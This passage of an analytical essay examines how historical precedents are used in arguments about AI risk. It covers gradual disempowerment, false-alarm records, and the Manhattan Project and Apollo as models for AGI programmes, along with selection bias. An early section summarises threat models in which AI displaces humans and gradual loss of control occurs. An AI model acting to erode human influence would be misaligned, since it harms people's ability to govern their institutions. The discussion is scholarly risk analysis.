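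Her precedents are climate change, in which each emission seems minor, and the build-up of nuclear weapons. She also cites COVID-19 to show how quickly a local crisis can now spread around the world. These cases support parts of the mechanism, but none ended in the collapse she describes. Her own scenario ends with a cyberattack that cuts power across three continents. The shock is part of her definition, but it also means that everyone can see on a particular day that something has gone wrong, which never happened with leaded petrol.

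In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence to AI without a final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions will have less reason to serve human interests, even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

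Their closest precedent is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to the public because it depends less on taxing its citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, which suggests that the effect also depends on which institutions existed before the revenue. They cite the tobacco industry's influence on governments and culture as an example of how power in one area can corrupt another. They compare a mild version of disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are flourishing in some ways but who have little influence within modern states.

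All of these precedents show mechanisms, but Kulveit and colleagues say that the full case has no precedent, because no earlier technology could replace people in nearly every role. If so, history can neither confirm their conclusion nor count strongly against it. They propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy, which would help with a harm that nobody could assign a date to.

Others have begun to take up the idea. For instance, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists gradual loss of control as a separate entry in a classification of catastrophic risks.

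Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies heading for catastrophe without meaningful opposition. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, though their resistance only brings more of it. Kulveit's team also explain at length why they expect resistance to fail. But the objection is historically sound, since people do organise against technologies that harm them. They organised against leaded petrol about half a century after Henderson's warning, with help from carmakers that needed to protect their catalytic converters.

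## Using technologies that proved safe to dismiss warnings

The European Environment Agency collected warnings that people should have heeded. Other writers have collected technologies that frightened people and then turned out well, and use them to argue that current fears about AI will look just as foolish.

### The argument from past fears

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made a prominent version of this argument in *Why AI will save the world*, writing that "every new technology that matters", from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic. He credited the website Pessimists Archive with documenting the pattern. The site reprints old newspaper articles about the dangers of typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, and highlights the alarming passages. A writer in Daily Maverick found all the articles "amusing in hindsight".

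Andreessen accepts that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, although critics tend to summarise him as claiming that the fears were always wrong. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, he says that a panic inflates "what may be a legitimate concern". He then argues against the main AI risks one at a time. So he uses the history mainly to explain why people are afraid, and needs the later arguments to show that they are mistaken. A reader who has just read about the fears of electric lighting, cars and radio will probably find those later arguments easier to accept.

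Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used similar examples at a debate in Toronto in June 2023, where he and Melanie Mitchell opposed the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). He mentioned Socrates, who thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church, which feared losing control of dogma because of the printing press, and people who thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 km/h. He too cited Pessimists Archive.

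It isn't clear how much weight LeCun put on these examples. A commenter on *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* remembered them as priming, and thought that Mitchell relied more on the record of overblown fears. *Munk Debate on AI* summarises LeCun's main argument as an engineering one, that developers make AI safe by building it in small steps and testing it as they go. He told The Hub much the same before the debate, comparing the task to making turbojets safe, and even named technologies that people gave up because they were too dangerous, including nuclear-powered cars.

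Some of the examples also don't belong on a list of mistaken fears. The Church did lose control of dogma, with help from the printing press, but most people today don't regard that as a harm. New Yorkers who feared electricity in 1889 had seen a lineman, John Feeks, electrocuted on overhead wires, and they demanded that the companies bury the wires. Cars now kill more than a million people a year. Cars and electric lighting have arguably done far more good than harm, but that doesn't make the people who warned about them wrong.

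### Warned or not, harmed or not

Each past technology fits in one of four cells, depending on whether anyone warned about it and whether serious harm followed.

| | Serious harm | No serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone warned** | Leaded petrol, asbestos | Typewriters, radio |
| **Nobody warned** | CFCs, which destroyed ozone for decades before anyone noticed | Velcro |

Pessimists Archive collects warnings that proved false, and the European Environment Agency mostly collected warnings that proved correct. Calculating how often warnings prove false requires both the number of false warnings and the total number of warnings. Neither collection has both, because each collector looked for warnings that had turned out a particular way. The survivorship objection to the argument from past fears is that a list of only unfounded fears can't show how often fears are unfounded.

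Andreessen's phrase "that matters" also tends to exclude technologies that people abandoned because they were dangerous, such as the hydrogen-filled passenger airship, since abandoned technologies seldom go on to matter. If the feared harm is human extinction, the top left cell will look empty however likely extinction was, because no one would survive to record it.

The bottom row also matters for judging whether a warning is evidence of danger. In the earlier pool of 1,000 technologies, 50 end in disaster. Suppose people warned about 45 of those 50 and 450 of the other 950.

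| | Disaster | No disaster | Share ending in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned about | 45 | 450 | 9% |
| Not warned about | 5 | 500 | 1% |

In this example 91% of warnings are false, so a sceptic who expects the next one to be false will usually be right. But a technology with a warning is about nine times as likely to end in disaster as one without, and a 9% chance of disaster may be far too high to ignore.

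Now suppose that every technology sets off a panic, as Andreessen claims. The bottom row is then empty, and the top row has 50 disasters and 950 other cases. The chance of disaster after a panic is 5%, the same as for technologies in general. If his claim is true, we should ignore the panic and use the base rate, which we can't get from Pessimists Archive. His claim doesn't show that AI is any safer than the average technology.

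The top right cell also mixes false alarms with warnings that led people to prevent the harm. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored dates with two-digit years. Little went wrong on 1 January, and people now cite the "millennium bug" as a panic over nothing. To classify the warning, we would have to know what would have happened without the repairs.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

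While preparing its first volume on missed warnings, the agency's editorial team invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable examples. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then looked for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes the study in more detail in the agency's second volume.

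They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", followed up references, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called regulatory false alarms. Most came from a few critics of regulation, and about a third appear in one work by Lieberman and Kwon on unfounded health scares.

A case had to meet two conditions to count as genuine. Regulators must have acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban, restriction or warning label, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence", defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then reviews by national agencies, then journal articles. If expert bodies disagreed, the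 researchers usually rejected the case, unless most scientists accepted an explanation for the disagreement.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed ("the jury is still out") | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
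| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The four genuine cases were all American:

- **Food irradiation.** The authorities approved irradiated canned bacon in 1963 and withdrew the approval in 1968, after a review found that animals fed on irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. Later reviews found such food safe for consumers.
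- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided that more corn should be planted because it expected the disease to devastate the crop again. The blight came back but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain resembling the 1918 influenza, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people had the vaccine. The epidemic never came. Officials stopped the programme after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that was at least five times as common among vaccinated people.
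- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the government required warning labels because the sweetener gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists now generally agree that it does not have this effect in humans.

Precedents contributed to the swine flu mistake. Officials knew that a new flu strain had never appeared without a major epidemic, and that vaccines had come too late in 1957 and 1968. These precedents were accurate, but there were only a few. But Hansen and Tickner think it isn't obvious, even in hindsight, that the decision was wrong.

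Only two of the four, saccharin and food irradiation, are false alarms about a technology. The other two are about a virus and a crop disease.

### How far the 88 cases can be trusted

The 28 cases coded as real risks damage the critics' argument, because the critics had called them false alarms. They include climate change, the destruction of the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Anyone who cites a list of false alarms should therefore check that each alarm was false.

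The count of four is less secure because Hansen and Tickner describe no independent coder and argue in the same chapter for more precaution. They acknowledge that interpreting the science is partly subjective and that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and they publish the full list so that others can check.

Their criteria also make it easier for a risk to count as real than for an alarm to count as false. They code acid rain as a real risk because an American government programme found damage to some highly sensitive mountain forests, although it found no known harm to most forests. Under this rule, a warning that exaggerated a danger tenfold still counts as correct. They also code Love Canal as a real risk, although Kuran and Sunstein think the alarm there went well beyond the evidence. For nuclear power, they argue that opponents also worried about waste and the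 cost of the electricity. Cost is a good reason not to build a reactor, but it has little to do with whether people exaggerated the danger.

Showing that an alarm was false takes a great deal of research. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans, and that people often describe saccharin and irradiated food as among the most tested hazards ever. If regulators banned a harmless substance and scientists then stopped studying it, its case would probably remain undecided permanently. All four genuine false alarms date from 1968 to 1977, which left decades for the evidence to accumulate.

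The false alarm rate depends heavily on what is counted. On their strict definition, 4 of the 88 cases are false alarms, or about 5%. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be harmless, the total would be 36, or 41%. A count of false warnings that includes those regulators didn't act on might also add the 11 unregulated alarms, for a total of 47, or 53%. That is an upper limit, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

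None of these measures the share of warnings that prove false, because the 88 cases are a sample of accusations of over-regulation. The list omits warnings that nobody disputes and false alarms that everyone has forgotten. Regulators also screen out many weak warnings before acting. Hansen and Tickner themselves cite slow procedures, court review and cost-benefit tests as reasons why false alarms are rare. That rarity may reflect well on regulators, but it is little evidence of how reliable the people who raise alarms are.

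They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. To support that, they would have needed to count both kinds of mistake in the same set of warnings. Instead, they found that critics who allege a false alarm usually cannot prove it, which is useful but does not show that false alarms are rarer than missed warnings.

### How often warnings prove wrong

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to measuring the rate. He used 31 health warnings about technology that Edward Lawless had earlier identified as public controversies between 1948 and 1971 (Resources, *True Warnings and False Alarms*). They included warnings about thalidomide, DDT, asbestos and cyclamates (Resources for the Future, *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*, 2004). Using later evidence, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 (42%) were false.

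By contrast, Lawless chose the cases because they were controversial, which doesn't depend directly on who turned out to be right. But the sample is small, so even if it were random, the true rate of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. The coding is also open to dispute. Hansen and Tickner list the flavouring monosodium glutamate (MSG) and mercury in fish among Mazur's alleged false alarms, but code both as real risks. Recoding them would lower his rate from 42% to 35%.

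Sceptics can fairly reply that the record contains too many true warnings, because most alarms never become a public controversy or a case study. When somebody predicts in a sermon or a letter to an editor that a new machine will ruin the young, and nothing happens, the prediction is forgotten. When harm does follow, lawyers and historians look for the first person who foresaw it, which is how we know about the factory inspector who reported on asbestos in 1898. If a true warning were five times as likely as a false one to reach Lawless's list, the odds formula would turn Mazur's 13 false to 18 true into 65 to 18, and 78% of warnings would be false. Nobody knows whether five is the right number, but the bias probably does run in that direction. Pessimists Archive helps because it recovers the kind of alarm that other records lose.

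However, we wouldn't learn much about a specialist's specific warning by adding thousands of vague alarms to the reference class. Mazur found that warnings more often proved true when the news source was ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when it was a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more likely to be true if no other health scares were in the news when they appeared. The amount of hype made no difference. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT doesn't fit these patterns well, since she wrote as a journalist, soon after other health alarms.

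The size of the feared harm matters too. Victorian doctors wrongly feared that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, but they didn't predict the end of civilisation. According to the summary in Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, one reply to the historical examples in the Toronto debate was that superhuman AI would differ in kind from earlier technologies. If so, the mistaken fears about trains are weak evidence against warnings about AI, though a claim of unprecedented danger can also be mistaken.

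### A dataset of predicted catastrophes

People who take AI risk seriously have proposed collecting past predictions that a new technology would cause a societal catastrophe. For each prediction, researchers would record whether several people working on the technology thought it was dangerous, whether those who gave the warning were also building it, and how rigorous the argument was, in particular whether it could have survived scrutiny at the time. The proposed budget is up to $20,000, for researchers who could finish within about two months.

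Nobody seems to have published such a dataset as of October 2026. Mazur's 31 cases are the nearest substitute, but they concern health risks, so they can't show how often predictions of societal collapse are right.

The details of past warnings could support either side. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined and rejected the idea, so the case would count as a false alarm without expert support. Sceptics could answer with molecular nanotechnology. In the early 2000s some of the people who knew most about it warned of arms races and of "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control.

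The outcome of the grey goo warning is hard to classify. No catastrophe followed, but nobody has built the machines either. The warning was wrong about how soon they would arrive, and whether they would be dangerous remains untested. Counting it as a false alarm is fair when estimating how often predicted catastrophes happen within a few decades, but misleading when estimating how often a feared technology proves safe once it exists.

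## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as models of what effort can achieve

No government has tried very hard to build the self-replicating machines described in the grey goo warning. To show what happens when a government does try, people cite two other precedents, the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb in 1945, and the Apollo programme, which first landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Both were *crash programmes*, which are large, urgent and usually state-funded efforts to reach a specific technical goal.

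### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission to monitor how trade with China affects national security. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first of the ten recommendations the commissioners considered most important, out of 32, and all twelve voted for the report. The report proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give AI supplies a "DX Rating", its highest priority level, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

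The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are different goals, since a system could match most people without surpassing the best of them. The recommendation also sets no budget or deadline.

A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. His executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Energy Secretary Chris Wright invoked both the Manhattan Project and Apollo in his department's announcement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called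 Genesis the "largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program", according to Scientific American.

People worried about AI use the same model. *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) called for a crash programme, arguing that normal government channels would be too slow. A Lawfare article objected to the Commission's proposal because it said the Manhattan Project was too narrow, and recommended another success, Apollo, as a better template.

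### Why risky methods look good among survivors

Companies copy other companies, but they can see only those that still exist, and business books concentrate on the best of them. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studies organisations, showed that a risky practice can look beneficial among the survivors even if it makes no difference to average performance across all companies, including those that failed.

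This happens because risky practices make both large successes and large failures more likely. Krakovsky (2004) reports that the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these entrepreneurs were unusually persistent and good at winning support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought someone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. A persuasive founder with a bad idea loses far more money than an unpersuasive one, but drops out of the sample.

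The same reasoning applies to crash programmes. Suppose a country runs 100 ordinary research projects, each of which produces benefits equal to its cost. It also runs 100 crash programmes of the same size, of which 10 produce benefits worth ten times their cost and 90 produce nothing. Total benefits equal total costs in both groups, so there is no reason to prefer either.

Now suppose that history keeps all 10 successful crash programmes and 5 of the 90 failures. A successful programme is then 18 times as likely as a failed one to be remembered, and the odds formula gives

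$$\frac{10}{90}\times\frac{10/10}{5/90}=\frac{2}{1}.$$

Among the 15 remembered programmes, 67% succeeded, although the true rate is 10%. Their average return is 6.7, so crash programmes look nearly seven times as good as ordinary projects. Crash programmes can look better than ordinary projects even when they are worse. If only 5 of the 100 had succeeded, their true average return would be 0.5, half that of the ordinary projects, but with the same rates of forgetting, the remembered ones would still average almost 5.

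Denrell argues that, for the reason just given, concentrating resources will look better among surviving organisations than spreading them over several options. This applies directly to crash programmes, which concentrate resources heavily.

Denrell also blames what amounts to outcome bias. He told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it ends well and reckless if it ends badly. He also said that when he asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, they answered that they were interested in success.

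A guide to "moonshots" from the Federation of American Scientists names Apollo, the Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project as the most notable examples, and lists a clear goal first among the things they have in common. Setting a clear goal may well be good advice, but three successes can't support it, because programmes that failed may have had clear goals too.

### The programmes that people leave out

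The table lists six programmes that are seldom mentioned alongside the Manhattan Project and Apollo, followed by three successes, two of which are not widely known. All costs are approximate, and only the Human Genome Project's is adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Dates | Goal | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear-powered aircraft | 1946–61 | A bomber able to stay in the air for days | $1 billion | A bomber carried a working reactor, but no reactor ever powered an aircraft |
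| Soviet crewed Moon landing | 1964–74 | Land a cosmonaut before the Americans got there | 2.4 billion roubles on the rocket alone | All four test launches of the rocket failed |
| US War on Cancer | From 1971 | Conquer cancer | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | No general cure; the death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third |
| US Synthetic Fuels Corporation | 1980–86 | Substitutes for 2 million barrels of oil a day by 1992 | Up to $88 billion envisaged, little of it spent | A handful of projects before it closed |
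| Japan's Fifth Generation project | 1982–92 | Computers that reason and understand ordinary language | $400 million | Fast parallel computers that hardly anyone bought |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–93 | Machine intelligence for military uses, including a self-driving vehicle | $1 billion | Advances in parallel computing, but no general machine intelligence |
| Proximity fuse | 1940–45 | Shells that explode when they come near a target | $1 billion | The US Navy was using them in combat by January 1943 |
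| US synthetic rubber | 1942–45 | Replace rubber from Asian plantations that Japan had seized | $700 million | More than 700,000 tonnes a year by 1944 |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | Sequence the human genome | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | A nearly complete sequence, two years early |

Including the Manhattan Project and Apollo, five of the eleven programmes reached their goals. The cases were hand-picked, and no full list of crash programmes exists to draw from, so this figure is not a success rate. But it is enough to show that the two famous successes are not obviously typical.

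The Soviet Moon programme is about the closest thing to a control group for Apollo, since it had the same goal in the same decade. It failed, and the Soviet government denied for about twenty years that it had been racing to land on the Moon. During that time, anyone compiling a list of crash programmes would have found only one Moon programme, and that one had succeeded. The Manhattan Project also had a failed counterpart in Germany's wartime uranium research, which never produced a self-sustaining reactor, let alone a bomb.

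Selection bias also affects which successes people cite. Gross and Sampat (2022) point out that the US Office of Scientific Research and Development ran dozens of wartime programmes besides atomic fission, yet policymakers who want to copy the wartime model often invoke the Manhattan Project instead. The proximity fuse, one of the office's projects, probably mattered a great deal to the war but is harder to use as a political slogan.

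The two programmes closest in subject to an AGI project are Japan's Fifth Generation and the American Strategic Computing programme, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched partly in response. None of the official statements quoted above mentions either. Computers now handle ordinary language very well, so neither programme shows that machine intelligence was unattainable. But today's systems use neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, whereas the Fifth Generation relied on programming in formal logic. More funding for the Japanese plan would probably have produced faster logic machines rather than computers that handle ordinary language well.

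### The same precedents before

Advocates used the two successes to promote at least two programmes in the table. In January 1971 President Nixon cited both the splitting of the atom and the Moon landings when he called for a campaign against cancer. *A "Manhattan Project" for climate change?* (Yang and Oppenheimer, 2007) quotes Senator J. Bennett Johnston, who predicted in 1980 that historians would recognise three American technological triumphs in the twentieth century: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the achievements of the new Synthetic Fuels Corporation.

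Oil prices fell, and private buyers lost interest in synthetic fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) also attributes the end of the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1986 to environmental problems, administrative difficulties and lack of support from the Reagan administration.

Johnston had the same two precedents that Secretary Wright had in 2025, and he found no warning in them. Two bad predictions don't prove that a third will be bad, and cancer research has saved many lives. But precedents that support every proposed crash programme equally can't help anyone tell good proposals from bad ones. That requires comparing the conditions under which the programmes worked.

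### What the two successes had in common

Deborah Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo for the Congressional Research Service because members of Congress wanted a crash programme on energy. She considered funding, the perceived threat, how clear the goal was, and who would use the technology.

In 2008 dollars, federal energy research cost $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, more than either the Manhattan Project (about $22 billion) or Apollo (about $98 billion). From 1975 to 1980 it received about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average. But the Manhattan Project and Apollo took a larger share of the economy, each reaching 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, compared with 0.1% for energy research.

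The other differences, in goals and customers, were larger. The Manhattan Project had to build a bomb, and Apollo had to land people on the Moon and bring them back. Energy research had to produce fuel from diverse sources, at a price buyers would pay, without harming the environment, and those aims often conflict. The government was also the only customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas private companies and households would have to buy any new source of energy.

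In *Technology policy and global warming*, Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010) favor strong government support for new technology but call proposals for a climate Manhattan Project "wrongheaded", mainly because the users would be different. A government that develops a technology for its own use doesn't need to persuade anyone to adopt it. Low-carbon technologies have to replace equipment that people already own and trust, in industries from dairy farming to electricity, and engineers have to keep improving them for decades.

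Cost was a minor concern in building the bomb. Yang and Oppenheimer describe contracts in which the government covered all of a company's costs and paid a fee on top. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials first estimated $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about fifteen times as much over a longer period. Congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funds without knowing what they were for.

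Fabius Maximus' *Could a new "Manhattan Project" produce radically new energy sources?* (2010) describes the Manhattan Project and Apollo as engineering projects whose underlying science was already well developed. This fits Apollo better than the Manhattan Project. Chemists had discovered fission only in December 1938, and in 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory had to abandon its original design for a plutonium bomb and develop another. The project's managers were uncertain enough to develop two fuels at once. Still, by 1941 physicists had calculated roughly how much uranium a bomb would need, so they had good reason to think one was possible.

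These criteria explain why energy was a poor candidate, but they don't separate the programmes that succeeded from those that failed. The nuclear-powered aircraft had one clear goal, one military customer and a Soviet threat to justify it, but it failed, as did the Soviet Moon programme. The synthetic rubber and human genome programmes succeeded even though their products had many users. Much of the rubber went into ordinary tyres, and thousands of independent laboratories use the genome sequence. A single customer probably helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

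Goals also look clearer in hindsight. The same Congressional Research Service document that calls Apollo's goal "clear and singular" lists five official goals, including scientific exploration and pre-eminence in space. Most people remember only the Moon landing, which was broadcast live. The Manhattan Project began as a race against a German bomb, but Germany surrendered before the first test. If the whole war had ended before the bomb was ready, people might now describe the project as an expensive response to a threat that didn't exist.

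### How well AI fits the model

Genesis looks more like the energy programme than like Apollo. Trump's order required the Secretary of Energy to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from biotechnology to nuclear fusion, and the Department of Energy wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. People will be able to argue indefinitely about whether science has become twice as productive, whereas it was obvious whether Apollo 11 had landed.

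An AGI programme would have a narrower goal, though the Commission's two definitions leave it unclear. The science behind AI is in between. Researchers have found regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it predicts text, which is more than the designers of the Fifth Generation had. But nobody can use those relationships to predict how much computing power a system needs to equal people at every task.

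The customer criterion counts in favour of a programme to build more capable AI, because AI companies already have millions of paying customers, whereas synthetic fuel failed when private buyers disappeared. The same criterion weakens the case for copying a wartime project, whose purpose was to make something no private company would have made.

AI safety fits this model less well. Yang and Oppenheimer distinguish two reasons why markets produce too little clean technology. Inventors can't capture the full value of their research, and polluters don't pay for the damage they do. Subsidised research helps with the first problem but not the second, so a clean technology may exist and go unused. A safety method could also go unused if it made AI systems slower or costlier and nobody required companies to adopt it. The government could fund the research, but it would be only one of many users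 of the method, and the others include the companies that would have to pay the added costs.

Mowery and colleagues suggest looking at other American successes, including computing. From the 1940s, the military and several civilian agencies funded research on semiconductors and computers in universities and companies, and the military bought the early products at high prices. Because no single agency was in charge, researchers could try many approaches while nobody knew which would work, and this eventually led to the internet. Computing is also an example chosen because it succeeded, but it is the field that AI belongs to. People rarely cite it because the effort had no name and no launch date.

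### Feasibility and scale

Defenders of the two precedents can reply that they never claimed to estimate a success rate. They cite the Manhattan Project to show that a committed government can achieve something extraordinary, or to convey how large an effort they want. One success is enough to show that such an achievement is possible, and a comparison of size does not depend on how often such projects succeed.

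The reply works for some claims. Apollo proved that a democracy can spend 0.4% of its GDP in a year on one technical goal in peacetime and reach it. Yang and Oppenheimer reject the Manhattan Project as a design for climate policy but accept that it might make sense as a rallying symbol.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo show that governments can organise large projects, but not that a particular project is feasible. The bomb was possible because of facts about uranium and plutonium, which have no bearing on whether researchers can build AGI within a few years or make it safe. Somebody else might have built the bomb soon anyway, in which case the Manhattan Project shows how effort changes when a technology arrives and who owns it, more than whether it exists.

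Advocates could also argue that a large enough benefit justifies a low chance of success. In the invented example, crash programmes with a 10% success rate broke even because successes returned ten times their cost. If a success would return a hundred times its cost, a 10% chance is an excellent investment despite the many failures. This is a respectable argument for a crash programme on AI safety, but it depends on estimates of the benefit and the chance of success, and Apollo provides neither. A legislator who estimates the chance of success from memory of famous programmes will use a figure closer to 67% than to 10%.

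*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, in the Washington Examiner, reports that experts consulted in one forecasting exercise cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo for the advantages of strong government leadership, such as coordination and security. The experts also recognised that today's AI research lacks the centralised, government-led structure of those programmes.

Claims about scale are the easiest to check, and those made for Genesis aren't obviously true. A programme that took the same share of the American economy as Apollo did at its peak would now cost roughly $120 billion a year. Trump's order provides no money, and several of its main tasks, including the first demonstration of the research platform, depend on available appropriations. The Department of Energy plans to draw on about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff who already work for it, while Apollo at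 its height employed about 400,000 people. Kratsios may have been counting data and supercomputers, which can't be fairly compared with anything from the 1960s.

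## Drawing governance lessons only from successes

Anyone who looks at three successful moonshots and concludes that clear goals matter is *selecting on the dependent variable*, or choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. Writers on governance do the same when they study only the treaties and agencies that worked and list what they had in common.

Suppose nine of ten successful international regimes (sets of rules and institutions for controlling a technology) had a scientific consensus about the danger, and so did 27 of 30 failed ones. Consensus would look decisive to someone who studied only the successes, even though it was equally common among the failures.

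| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 9 | 27 | 25% |
| No consensus | 1 | 3 | 25% |

In a hypothetical set of 40 governance regimes, 10 succeeded, and 9 of those 10 had a consensus. If 27 of the 30 failures also had one, the success rate was 25% with or without consensus, so consensus made no difference. If only 9 of the failures had one, the success rate was 50% with consensus and about 5% without it. The ten successes are the same in both cases, so studying them more carefully can't show which case is true.

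### Labour repression and growth

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, found an argument of this kind in research on economic growth. Scholars had asked what Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had in common during their fast economic growth, and noticed that all five governments tightly controlled workers and unions. Many concluded that repressing labour helps poor countries grow, and they offered plausible mechanisms, for instance that it attracts foreign investors or keeps skilled workers cheap for exporters.

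Geddes tested the claim on developing countries in general. She used American government reports on human rights to score each country from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent legal strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. She left out Communist countries, because the theory didn't apply to them, and countries where something else, such as oil wealth or a long civil war, probably dominated growth.

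Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries, but 7% across the full set of countries, where the slope was slightly negative. Some versions of the theory that repression aids growth apply only to countries that have already begun to industrialise, but among those at least as advanced as South Korea, repression accounted for 1%.

A sample of East Asian countries can give a misleading result even if nobody chose them for their growth. Growth there averaged 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa, so choosing countries from that region was almost the same as choosing them for high growth.

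Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubt that the contrast is so sharp. They point out that the more advanced group seems to omit Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines, and that without those three the East Asian correlation would depend on a single country. They would also reclassify Chile, Argentina and Uruguay, where they think powerful labour movements contributed to economic crises that were followed by repression. With both changes they expect a substantial positive correlation, though they don't calculate it.

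Geddes says her simple test can't show that the theory is false, so the question about labour remains open. But the original inference was still bad, because it was based on five countries that all repressed labour and so had no evidence about what happens in countries that don't.

### Cutting off the bottom of the graph

Studying only successes can also make a real cause look weak. The political scientists King, Keohane and Verba warn about this in *Designing Social Inquiry*, and Collier and Mahoney illustrate it with a graph of invented data. They suggest reading the horizontal axis, $x$, as how civic-minded a region is and the vertical axis, $y$, as how well its government performs. Across all the regions, the best-fitting line is

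$$y = 15.5 + 0.77x.$$

If a researcher keeps only the governments that score 120 or more, the slope falls from 0.77 to 0.18. This is called truncation.

The line predicts a score of 123 for a region with $x=140$, so a typical region at that level stays in the sample. It predicts 62 for a region with $x=60$, which stays in only if other factors, such as wealth, add at least 58 points. The less civic regions that remain therefore had unusual help. They perform almost as well as the more civic ones, so civic-mindedness seems hardly to matter. Truncation pushes the estimated effect towards zero when there is one cause, and usually does so when there are several. King, Keohane and Verba suggest treating the estimate as a lower bound on the true effect. Choosing regions by $x$ doesn't cause this bias, provided the relationship is a straight line.

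A study of only successful regimes can therefore mistake a feature they all share, such as consensus in the example above, for a cause of success, and can overlook a feature that varies among them, such as funding, even though it separates successes from failures.

Collier and Mahoney also question Geddes's result because truncation should have weakened the correlation among the fast-growing East Asian countries, but she found a stronger one there. They suspect that repression has different effects in different kinds of country, which is a separate problem from truncation.

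Case studies are especially prone to treating an unusual advantage as a general lesson. A regime that succeeded against the odds probably had some such advantage, perhaps a brilliant chairman or a well-timed scandal. A historian who studies the regime closely will find that advantage and describe it correctly, but would be wrong to recommend it to everyone else, since most regimes may succeed or fail for more ordinary reasons.

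### What successes alone can show

King, Keohane and Verba write that "nothing whatsoever can be learned" about causes from studies whose cases all have the same outcome, and advise researchers to "avoid them!" Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far, and note that King, Keohane and Verba accept such studies as a possible first step later in the same book. When little is known about an outcome, a researcher who knows two cases well may learn more than one who misclassifies forty. Geddes also values such studies as a source of hypotheses.

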